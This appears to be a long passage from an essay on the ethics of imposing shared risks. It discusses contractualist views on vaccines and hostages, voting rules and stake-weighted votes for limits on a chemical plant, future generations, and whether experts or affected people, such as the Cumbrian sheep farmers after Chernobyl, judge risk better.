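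Someone who counts only expected deaths ranks the second and third vaccines equally. On the *ex ante* view, the second vaccine is best and the third is worst, because a 0.1 per cent chance of death is a much weaker complaint than a paralysed leg. On the *ex post* view, the first vaccine is best, because under either of the others it is practically certain that some child will die, and that child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

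Frick defends the *ex ante* choice by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, death is worth 0, and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The first vaccine gives her 8 for certain and the second gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same calculation applies to each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens, the authorities can tell every family that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child, given what was known at the time.

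Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it, because it makes the acceptability of a risk depend too much on what people happen to know. Suppose doctors identify the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine cannot save, then lose the names in a computer failure. As far as anyone can tell, each child now faces a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so on Frick's view the third vaccine becomes acceptable, even though the same 1,000 children will die.

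In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot into the one weak box and kill Zeta, or shoot at the 25 strong ones and disfigure the people inside, which lowers the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Under both versions of contractualism, we should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's life then has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the *ex ante* view he may kill. It is hard to see why opaque glass should matter so much. On the same reasoning, a company could weaken its neighbours' complaints by not finding out which of them have bad lungs. Frick would excuse the company's ignorance only if there were good reasons not to spend more on finding out.

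Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to solve this problem by counting a person's complaint in full if her fate is already fixed, even when nobody can name her. Suppose a government can contain a deadly pathogen only by releasing a hazard over Florida, where one known man will lose his leg, or over California, where one unknown person with a genetic predisposition will die. Each of 40 million Californians seems to face a trivial risk, but the one with the predisposition is certain to die if the hazard is released there, so Steuwer would spare that person. The same reasoning deals with the examples of the lost names and the company that doesn't test its neighbours. If a giant roulette wheel picked the Californian victim at random instead, nobody's fate would be fixed beforehand, and Steuwer would allow the release over California to save the man's leg. Michael Otsuka,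 the philosopher who devised the two cases, would spare the Californian in both.

The *ex post* view avoids these puzzles about knowledge, but it again allows almost nothing to go ahead. In Endörfer's version of the air travel case, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be hurt. Losing an arm is worse than missing any number of holidays, so the *ex post* view requires grounding every aircraft.

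Endörfer's solution is compensation. If an injured person receives enough money to make up for the injury, say $500,000, her remaining complaint doesn't outweigh the passengers' interest in flying. The *ex ante* view can't explain why the money should go to her. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance costs the same $5 million and has the same average value to each of them, but it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his 50 cents. This is a good argument for paying the people who are actually hurt, though it helps less with a chemical plant, where the main danger is death.

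Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists face this sort of choice everywhere, because many of their principles amount to adding up harms under another name and the rest would forbid all action if they covered ordinary risky conduct. Frick's preference for the second vaccine over the first does match what a simple sum of the children's welfare would recommend. But his view also distinguishes the second vaccine from the third and, unlike adding up expected deaths, it protects the one person in Hansson's example. The *ex ante* view therefore seems the better guide for ordinary shared risks, provided that it includes something like Steuwer's repair and that injured people receive compensation afterwards.

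Neither version gives anyone a veto, because an objection counts only if it is reasonable. A regulator could apply the test without speaking to anyone at risk. She would also have to supply numbers such as the 8 for life with a paralysed leg. A parent who rated that life at 9.995, almost as good as full health, would prefer the first vaccine, but the authorities can make only one.

### What one person may still refuse

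Individual consent cannot be the general rule for shared risks. Any way to stop one refusal from blocking a project requires someone to decide, for people who may disagree, the threshold, the compensation, the terms of an exchange or what counts as a reasonable objection. If the people at risk are to decide these things, they must do so together, by a procedure that can overrule some of them. They also need fair terms, since a majority of a plant's 5,000 neighbours could otherwise vote to put the most dangerous tank beside the street with the fewest residents. Fair terms alone might justify the plant, but whoever judged them fair would then be making the decision.

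A single person can still refuse some risks. She can refuse an operation or a dangerous job, because other people can make their own choices about those. She can also refuse to take part in an experiment, such as McCarthy's example of deliberate exposure to radiation. A vote by the other residents would not make it permissible to use her in this way.

Her refusal should also count when she would bear far more of the risk than anyone else. Suppose most of the plant's neighbours face a one in a million chance of death each year, while a woman whose house is next to the fence faces one in 100. Cheaper chemicals are not a fair exchange for that risk, even if the other residents outvote her. The company could offer to buy her house, but if she refused to sell, it would have to move the tank or make it much safer.

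McCarthy adds that even people who may impose a risk without consent should ask for it first if asking is not too difficult. A company can easily ask one household, but it can't ask a million people along a river. If the woman at the fence faced the same one-in-a-million chance as everyone else, the company should still listen to her. She could campaign and vote against the plant, but she could not stop it alone.

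## How can many people's tolerances become one limit, and whose count?

Five households live near a chemical plant. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but the same containment wall protects them all, so they need a single limit. The table shows the highest yearly risk of death each household will tolerate and its stake, meaning how much the decision affects its interests. The Allens, for example, have small children and can't afford to move, while the Evanses could leave next month.

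| Household | Tolerated risk (deaths per million people a year) | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1 | 4 |
| Brown | 5 | 3 |
| Clark | 10 | 1 |
| Davis | 50 | 1 |
| Evans | 100 | 1 |

Suppose each household wants the limit to match its own figure, because a looser limit would be too dangerous and a stricter one would take away jobs or cheap heating. If all five must agree, the limit is 1, since the Allens will veto anything higher. If each household has one vote, the limit is 10, which beats every other figure by at least three votes to two. If each household gets votes equal to its stake, the limit is 5, which beats 1 by six votes to four and beats 10 by seven to three.

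They could also take the average, which is about 33, but then a household could shift the result by exaggerating. If the Evanses claimed to tolerate 1,000, the average would rise to 213, while an equal vote would still give 10.

### Who is affected?

So far only the five households have had a say. The all-affected principle, which Nozick attacked with his example of the suitors, would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The American political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but it troubled him. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results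 affected them so much.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepted conclusions of this kind in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz (2015) sets out and criticises in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Applied to a chemical plant, Goodin's argument is roughly as follows. A government will build the plant in one of two towns, and only that town will face the danger. If only people the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. The list must therefore include everyone any option could affect. But the government could also spend the money on a hospital in a third town, or on medicine for another country. Almost everyone alive could gain or lose from almost any decision, so Goodin concluded that the all-affected principle would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

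Goodin admitted that this was impractical and proposed looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz doubts that the ideal helps anyone find it. If the whole world can't vote on the plant, the nation isn't necessarily the next best electorate, because whatever rules out a world vote may also count against a national one.

Goodin also thought that including too many people would do no harm. People with nothing at stake would abstain or vote at random, and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. If a decision affected 1,000 people and a million unaffected people could also vote, the million could decide the outcome for the thousand. Even random votes don't cancel out exactly. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the two sides will differ by about 800 votes on average. If the affected thousand preferred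 a stricter limit by 600 to 400, the coin-tossers would overturn their choice about 42 per cent of the time.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone who must obey the resulting law. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle produces a much more manageable electorate, but it suits risk badly. A family just across a national border from the plant could die in an explosion but would have no vote, while a family at the far end of the country would have one.

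The principle does not keep foreigners out altogether, either. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states commonly claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency or plans terrorism. Foreigners are subject to those laws, so they should apparently vote on them. Goodin thinks local electorates once made sense because neighbours dealt with one another more often, more deeply and more predictably than with people far away, so distance was a convenient stand-in for how much people affected one another. Distance still predicts fairly well who will be harmed by an explosion, but not who will be harmed by pollution that crosses oceans.

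Fung and Gray take an extreme case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries a milder climate but brings others worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

But not everyone with a claim to a say needs a vote. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* lists other kinds of influence, including protest, legal standing and representation by campaign groups. Lagerspetz argues that being affected usually gives people only a right to be heard, which might include a right to appeal or to demand that officials reconsider. This makes a very wide principle workable, but gives most people a much weaker power than the right to set a limit.

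### Votes in proportion to stakes

The all-affected principle doesn't determine how much say each person should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey address this with the proportionality principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." People with no stake get no power, and the only person with a stake, like the solitary climber, decides alone. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in general elections.

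They give three reasons for the principle. The first is equal respect, because it is disrespectful to let people who barely care about the result overrule people with a great deal to lose. The second is autonomy, since people control more of their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most. The third is a theorem about voting.

Suppose that, in a choice between two options, each voter's weight equals the difference that the choice makes to her interests. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the side with more to gain will always win. In symbols, let *I*ᵢ(*x*) be how well person *i* fares under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that converts this into a score. Her weight in a vote between *x* and *y* is

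*w*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|.

Option *x* wins if the weights of the people who do better under *x* add up to more than the weights of those who do better under *y*. Each weight is simply the size of that person's gain or loss, so this happens exactly when

Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) > Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)).

The function *f* can give priority to people who are badly off. Suppose a looser limit would lower one poor family's well-being from 4 to 1 and raise that of four comfortable families from 16 to 17 each. If *f* leaves these numbers unchanged, the looser limit is better, because the total gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 3. If *f* takes their square roots, the poor family's loss counts as 2 − 1 = 1, while each comfortable family's gain counts as only about 0.12. The stricter limit is then better, because the loss of 1 exceeds the total gain of about 0.49.

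The theorem also removes a well-known problem with majority voting. Suppose three streets are choosing among three sites for a tank. The first street ranks the sites A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so every site loses to another. The theorem's weights give each site one total score, and the site with the highest score wins.

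Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing everyone's stakes would not let an official work out the best option without a vote, because a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which option she prefers. An official might know that the Allens have a lot to gain or lose without knowing whether they fear an explosion more than losing their jobs.

The table simplifies the stakes by giving each household one fixed weight, whereas the theorem requires new weights for each pair of options. The Allens may have a lot at stake in a choice between limits of 1 and 100, but almost nothing in a choice between 1 and 2. Fixed weights give them more influence than the Evanses, but don't guarantee that a limit of 5 is best for the five households as a group.

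Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule based only on autonomy. Each person's vote is weighted by how much the particular decision affects her, regardless of her votes on other decisions. For example, three streets might each want a flood barrier that would protect only that street and cost the other two a little money. With equal votes, every barrier would lose two to one, whereas weighting votes by stake would get each street its barrier.

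Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule could give more votes to a badly off person whom a decision barely affects than to a better-off person whose plans depend on it. They seem to misread the formula, because someone who fares about the same under either option has a weight close to zero, however poor she is. Their more serious objection is that somebody has to choose *f* before anyone votes, and people disagree about how much priority the poor should have.

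*Double Voting* (Goodin and Tanasoca 2014) starts from the ideal that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. As Angell and Huseby describe the proposal, each person would have the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect her. This would stop someone who owns property in several countries from collecting extra votes. But people who face the most hazards would have the least power over each one. A woman who lives near a chemical plant, under a flight path and below a dam would have to split her votes three ways, while a neighbour who worried only about the plant could use all his votes on it.

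Voters could instead do the weighting themselves. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca considers keeping votes equal and having each voter give other people's interests their proper weight when deciding how to vote. No official would have to measure anyone's stake, but the Allens would have to trust the Evanses to weigh the Allens' interests fairly.

### Beneficiaries have stakes too

Suppose six other people get cheap heating from the plant but live too far away to be in danger from it, and each would tolerate a limit of 100. If they and the five households vote equally, the limit becomes 100, because seven of the eleven voters want it. Weighting votes by stake may not change the result. If each of the six has a stake of 2, they have 12 votes in total. The Evanses, who also want 100, add one vote, so 100 still wins by 13 votes to the other four households' 9.

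The proportionality principle therefore gives power to everyone with a stake in the decision, including those who would benefit, and not only to those who bear the risk. The neighbours of a proposed plant would decide alone only if nobody else had much to gain or lose, which is rarely true.

A defender of the neighbours could reply that only harms give people a right to take part. Lagerspetz thinks this is so clear that most writers don't bother to mention it. On this view, the six beneficiaries have no vote and the weighted limit goes back to 5. But whether something is a harm or a missed benefit depends on the starting point. If a strict limit closed an old plant, the six would lose heating they already had, which looks like a harm and so would give them a vote. If it stopped a new plant from opening, they would only miss a gain and would have no vote.

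A more promising argument is that cheap heating is worth much less than a life. If each beneficiary's stake were 0.5 instead of 2, the limit would stay at 5, by seven votes to six. This works for six people, but a plant may have thousands of customers. If 10,000 of them each had a stake of only 0.001, they would have ten votes in total and, with the Evanses' vote, could raise the limit to 100 by eleven votes to nine.

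This is the problem of the World Cup viewers again, and the theorem doesn't solve it. A more sharply curved *f* gives more protection to the badly off, but enough tiny gains to others can still outweigh their interests. Angell and Huseby avoid this by forbidding voters to sacrifice some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. But this restriction doesn't determine how to count the votes.

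Differences in turnout can accidentally help a minority with more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that when 40 per cent of voters have high stakes and 60 per cent have low stakes, the minority can win if enough of the majority stay at home. With 1,000 voters, the minority would win by 360 to 300 if 90 per cent of its members voted and only 50 per cent of the majority did. But a company with a large advertising budget could easily bring more of the majority to the polls.

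A safer arrangement would combine a vote with a ceiling on the risk to any one person. Residents could choose any limit up to, say, 100 in a million, but no majority could expose the woman beside the fence to more than that without her agreement. Another option is to require two majorities to change the limit, one among the people at risk and one among everyone with a stake. In the example, the households would block any increase above 10, and the full group of eleven would block any reduction below 100. A limit already between those figures would stay where it was, so whoever first set it would have a great deal of power.

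### Who measures the stakes?

The limit is 5 when each beneficiary's stake is 0.5, and 100 when it is 2. An official who can choose which stake to use has more power over the limit than any voter.

The official has no neutral way to choose. Suppose a neighbour faces a risk of death of ten in a million a year. At the American value of $14.2 million for each death prevented, removing that risk is worth $142 a year, so a customer who saves $300 a year on heating has the larger stake. But if the official compares the worst that could happen to each of them, the neighbour has the larger stake, because the customer could lose only $300 and the neighbour could die.

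In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö tentatively suggests measuring a person's stake in a decision by how much better its best possible outcome would be for her than its worst. This measure favours the neighbour if an explosion counts as a possible outcome. But it also gives someone with a one in a billion chance of dying as many votes as someone with a one in 100 chance.

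If the official takes probability into account, she also has to decide whose estimate to use. The neighbours may think an explosion is a hundred times more likely than the company does. They have large stakes and many votes if they are right, but small stakes and few votes if the company is right. The official would have to settle much of the dispute before she could allocate the votes. Lagerspetz objects more generally that weighted voting works only if people already agree on the issue, the interests involved, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them, which are the things they usually argue about in politics.

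The history of weighted voting isn't encouraging either. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland in which voters had between one and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, which let the richest 13 to 20 per cent of men dominate politics. Supporters of these systems said public decisions affected property owners more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by human flourishing instead of money, and Angell and Huseby argue that a poor community's traditional way of life can outweigh a billionaire's investment. Either approach is better than weighting votes by tax, but whoever chooses the measure could still choose badly.

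Giving people votes in proportion to their risk can insult some of them, even if the risk is measured accurately. An 85-year-old will probably live with a plant's danger for fewer years than a 20-year-old, so votes strictly proportional to risk would give her less say. The philosopher Axel Gosseries discusses a similar argument in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022). He observes that the same reasoning would give women extra votes because they tend to live longer than men. He also worries that old people, who already feel excluded in other ways, would take a smaller vote as a sign that they were worth less.

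Simple boundaries avoid some of these problems. Fung and Gray give the example of a parent–teacher association, which admits only the parents and teachers of one school. A government could give one vote on the plant's safety to every adult who lives within a certain distance of it. Nobody would have to reveal their health or income. But someone would still have to draw the boundary, and the beneficiaries would complain that they were outside it.

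### Children, foreigners and people not yet born

Children can't vote, yet a child who lives beside the plant may face its danger for longer than her parents do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that her interests should count in full, but that a trustee should exercise whatever share of power she can't yet use herself. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to judge her interests correctly. Parents usually know what their child needs now, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that they are especially good at judging her long-term political interests. They would spread the representation of children across all voters instead of giving parents extra votes. A decision about one plant affects a family more directly than a general election does, so the case for relying on parents is stronger here, although a father who works at the plant might give too much weight to his own job.

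Foreigners are a simpler case, because they can speak for themselves. Lagerspetz thinks that the American government may have a duty to consider his interests because its policies affect him, but that this doesn't entitle him to vote in its elections. That seems reasonable for a whole government, but it is less reasonable for a single hazard, such as a plant near the border that could explode, because families on both sides face the same danger. They could vote jointly on the plant's safety without the foreign families also getting a vote on taxes or schools.

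The hardest case is people who don't yet exist. Nuclear waste may endanger someone in 300 years who had no vote on where to bury it and got none of the electricity. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, explains that democracies tend to neglect such people because voters prefer benefits that come soon and politicians want results before they leave office. Thompson argues that not knowing what future people will want is no excuse for ignoring them, since we can safely assume they won't want toxic chemicals and foul air.

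Several writers have proposed giving future people representatives, for instance by reserving seats for them in parliament. Lawrence and Reder (2025) use the all-affected principle to develop a similar idea for international decisions. In another chapter of Bowman's collection, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius works out what would happen if representation were perfect. He imagines that each possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for her interests, with a weight equal to her stake.

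The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, the voting theorem extends to future people, and the vote always favours the largest total of well-being. Suppose one policy would lead to ten billion people with excellent lives and a stake of 100 each, and another to two trillion people with lives barely worth living and a stake of 1 each. The second group's angels win by two trillion votes to one trillion, and the eight billion or so people alive today could do little to change that. If existing can't be better than never existing, people who would be born under only one of the policies have no stake in the choice. The decision then belongs to people alive now and anyone who will be born either way. On that view, people who would never be born if humanity went extinct have no stake in preventing extinction.

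Tännsjö rejects the idea of representing future people, first because they can't hold their representatives to account. An official who claimed to speak for the people of 2300 could say whatever she liked, and none of them could vote her out. Lagerspetz agrees that people take part through a representative only if they can authorise her, but thinks such an official might still improve the decision. Tännsjö also suggests that if we can't include everyone affected, "it might be better to include none", because including only some may make things worse by biasing the vote in favour of those included.

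His second reason is that major political decisions don't affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense. A large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries it will have changed who exists. If we bury nuclear waste carelessly, the people who suffer from it would not have been born if we had been careful. As long as their lives are worth living, they have no reason to wish that we had chosen differently. Tännsjö still thinks that burying the waste carelessly may be wrong, but not because it wrongs anyone in particular. He would therefore have present voters look for the morally right answer instead of pretending to count future people's votes.

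This argument is much stronger for a national energy policy than for the thickness of a waste container. Tännsjö accepts that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms whoever eats it, even many generations later. He thinks such cases have little to do with politics, but an underground container that leaks after 300 years looks very much like the poisoned can. Engineers who choose a thinner steel wall may not affect who marries whom, so the person who drinks the contaminated water might well have existed either way.

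Thompson proposes that present citizens act as trustees for democracy. They can't know exactly what future citizens will want, so they should protect those citizens' ability to decide for themselves. For nuclear waste, this would be a reason to bury it where later people could find, monitor and move it. That might conflict with safety, since a store that is easy to reopen may also be easier to break into.

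A fixed rule would give future people a different kind of protection. Thompson discusses one that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed for savings: each generation should save as much as it would want all earlier generations to have saved. Under a similar rule for risk, a generation could not leave behind more danger than it would want to have inherited. If the five households and their contemporaries insist on a limit of 5 in a million for themselves, they could not leave a waste store that exposes later residents to a risk of 50 in a million. The limit for later residents might even have to be lower than 5 in a million, because they will get none of the benefits.

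None of these proposals lets future people accept the risk themselves. The Evanses can accept a risk of 100 in a million for themselves, but not for a child born next door in 2090. Majority voting already has a similar problem, since the Allens never accepted a limit of 5. But the Allens could vote and try to persuade the Clarks, and they can campaign to change the limit next year. The child born in 2090 can do none of this before the company builds the wall.

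When a danger outlasts the people who vote on it, the strong form of the claim can't be satisfied, because some of the people who would be harmed can't help set the limit. The weak form can't be satisfied either, because those people can't authorise anyone to set it for them. Present voters can still decide how much danger to live with themselves, but the danger they leave to later people needs a justification that doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

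## Do experts judge risk better than the people who face it?

Of the five households beside the plant, the Clarks will tolerate a yearly risk of 10 deaths per million people and the Evanses will tolerate 100. Those figures are useful only if somebody can tell whether the plant's actual risk is closer to 10 or to 100. If an engineer can tell and the households can't, that looks like a good reason to let the engineer decide. Some American lawyers and policy analysts go further, arguing that ordinary people's mistakes lead governments to spend heavily on small dangers while larger ones keep killing people.

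### What people know about what kills them

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. For each pair, people said which cause killed more Americans, and how many times more. Strokes killed almost twice as many as all accidents combined, but only about one person in five chose strokes. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of about 22, and the typical League member's by about 18. An error of that size is like mistaking a risk of one in 100,000 for one in 5,000.

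In another experiment, the researchers told 39 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate how many died each year from other causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

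The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They guessed less than half the true number of murders, although people often cite this research as proof that the public exaggerates dramatic deaths. They did exaggerate murder relative to less dramatic causes, thinking it killed four times as many people as diabetes when it killed half as many. Newspapers may be part of the reason. Over 184 days, the local paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes. When the researchers warned another group about such biases, its members still couldn't correct for them.

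No experts took these tests. The right answers came from official statistics, so a student with the same tables would have scored perfectly. The results support looking up the statistics, but they don't show how well experts would judge a risk without them, as they have to when estimating the chance of an explosion at a plant that has never had one.

### From alarm to regulation

Fear can make people's judgement worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 per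 cent chance, which is sensible enough. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as likely. A town that thought this way would demand much the same protective wall whether the chance of an explosion was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described how such fears affect government. The public becomes alarmed about a chemical, and Congress passes a strict law. Officials unsure of the science make cautious assumptions, which produce high estimates of the risk that alarm the public again. Breyer's best-known example is a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Burning more of the soil would have cost about $9.3 million and raised that to 245 days. The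 site was a swamp, and no children played there. Breyer proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, should compare risks across agencies and put money where it would do the most good.

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues at Harvard estimated the cost of 587 ways of saving lives. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. At these medians, saving one year of life by controlling toxic substances cost as much as saving about 147 years through medicine.

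Tengs and her supervisor, the policy analyst John Graham, then analyzed the 185 measures for which they had national data. They calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money in the most effective way, or save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

If the estimate is right, the case for relying on experts is moral as well as technical. When a frightened town wins an expensive precaution at a plant, the money may come from medical care that would have caught other people's illnesses before they became fatal. Those people bear a risk too, but nobody consults them about the plant.

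### The disputed 60,000

Much of the money that Tengs and Graham proposed to move may never have been spent. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the EPA had put only 11 into effect. If a rule would have cost $10 million but was never adopted, an analyst can still transfer that sum to vaccinations on paper and count the children saved, even though no company ever spent it.

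Tengs replied that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. The experts she consulted had said that companies might take some precautions without a rule. On those figures, the study must have counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use although no agency required them. Heinzerling, a law professor who had testified against Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, thinks it very unlikely that companies would adopt such costly measures voluntarily.

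She found other problems. The most expensive measure in the first study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed. Arsenic controls at glass plants appear twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million, because two analysts had reached different estimates. In an article for the free-market think tank NCPA, Tengs gave radiation controls at phosphorus plants as an example of a poor bargain, at $5.4 million per year of life saved. Such controls appear five times among the 185 measures.

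The calculations also left out illnesses that don't kill and damage to wildlife. They discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year, so preventing a cancer death 30 years from now counted for less than a quarter as much as preventing one today. Tengs defended this by pointing out that otherwise it would always seem better to bank the money and save more lives later. Heinzerling answered that nobody can wait 30 years and then prevent today's pollution. Donohue had defended discounting earlier in the same dispute, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*.

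These criticisms make the figure of 60,200 unreliable. The difference in cost between types of measure is harder to dismiss, because discounting a death by 30 years explains a factor of only about four, while the medians differ by a factor of 147. But even an accurate estimate would not show that Breyer's civil servants could save all those lives. Heinzerling calculates that the EPA could have achieved less than 2 per cent of the gain by rearranging its own priorities, and over half of the gain was in medicine. If a regulator decides not to make a company burn soil, the company keeps the money it would have spent, so the saving does not fund medical care.

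### When experts are too sure

In the 1970s, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven eminent engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer. When the embankment failed, the true height lay outside all seven ranges. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of this would have been less than 1 per cent. Their judgments probably weren't independent, because engineers learn similar methods and make similar assumptions, so a town can't protect itself simply by hiring more of them.

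In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures about the size of the Covid-19 pandemic by the end of that year. For each figure, they also gave a range that they were 75 per cent sure would contain the answer. Well-judged ranges should have contained about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the experts badly underestimated the pandemic. Even the most numerate quarter of the public did worse.

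This is the fairest comparison of how well the two groups estimate an unfamiliar risk, and the experts were more accurate. A town would do better to use the experts' estimate of the chance of an explosion than its own. It should also assume that the true figure could easily lie outside their range, and set its limit with a margin for that.

### What the sheep farmers knew

In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British hills. British scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May officials found lamb in Cumbria, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, when the legal limit was 1,000. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

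The three weeks came from a simple calculation. A lamb loses half the caesium in its body about every 12 days, so a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would be down to about 450 after three weeks, as long as it ate no more caesium.

Scientists expected the lambs to eat very little more caesium, because they had studied how caesium behaves in lowland clay. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plant roots can't absorb it. The hill soil is acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile there. The grass took it up, the lambs ate the grass, and the contamination continued. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, reports that scientists had also studied peaty soil, but only its physical properties, such as erosion. Bell and Shaw (2005), in *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, also trace the early optimism to the belief that clay would hold the caesium.

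In July, the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions had covered about 9,700 farms and four million sheep. The Independent reported that 26 years later they still applied to 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last of them on 1 June 2012.

Wynne, a sociologist, interviewed Cumbrian farmers about their dealings with the scientists. In one trial, researchers spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see if it would lock up the caesium, and fenced sheep into separate plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

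The farmers also knew that contamination could vary between neighbouring farms, or within a single farm, while official figures treated whole areas alike. They knew the valleys didn't have enough grass to keep every flock off the hills. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs until radioactivity fell. Farmers who did so ran short of grazing, missed the best time to sell and sometimes lost their compensation.

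But their experience didn't tell them how caesium behaves in peat. Scientists found the mistake because measurements stayed high and they looked for the reason. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, by February 1988 the government was dismissing a landowners' report because it relied on a study of American silt, which had little to do with "our upland peaty soils".

People near other hazards may also know less about them than these farmers knew about sheep. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book modelled on Wynne's work, notes that most of the local people interviewed for it had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The farmers had spent their working lives on the hills, while someone who moved next to a chemical plant last year may know very little about it.

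The main risk bearers were the people who ate lamb, most of whom lived elsewhere. The ban protected them, and the farmers paid for it. Because of what they knew, the farmers were entitled to help design the tests and restrictions, but they had no special insight into how much radioactivity other people should eat. When the Food Standards Agency finally reconsidered that question, independent consultants estimated that even the people who ate the most affected lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, compared with the usual public limit of 1 millisievert. The agency presented the findings to farmers and discussed the next steps with them.

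By then, some scientists had regained the farmers' trust. Nisbet describes researchers from a local institute who stayed on farms for several days, talked about their work and admitted what they didn't know. The farmers thought better of them for it, but still distrusted central government.

### What a death count leaves out

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. League of Women Voters members and students put nuclear power first. A group of 15 professional risk assessors put it 20th, below swimming and non-nuclear electric power.

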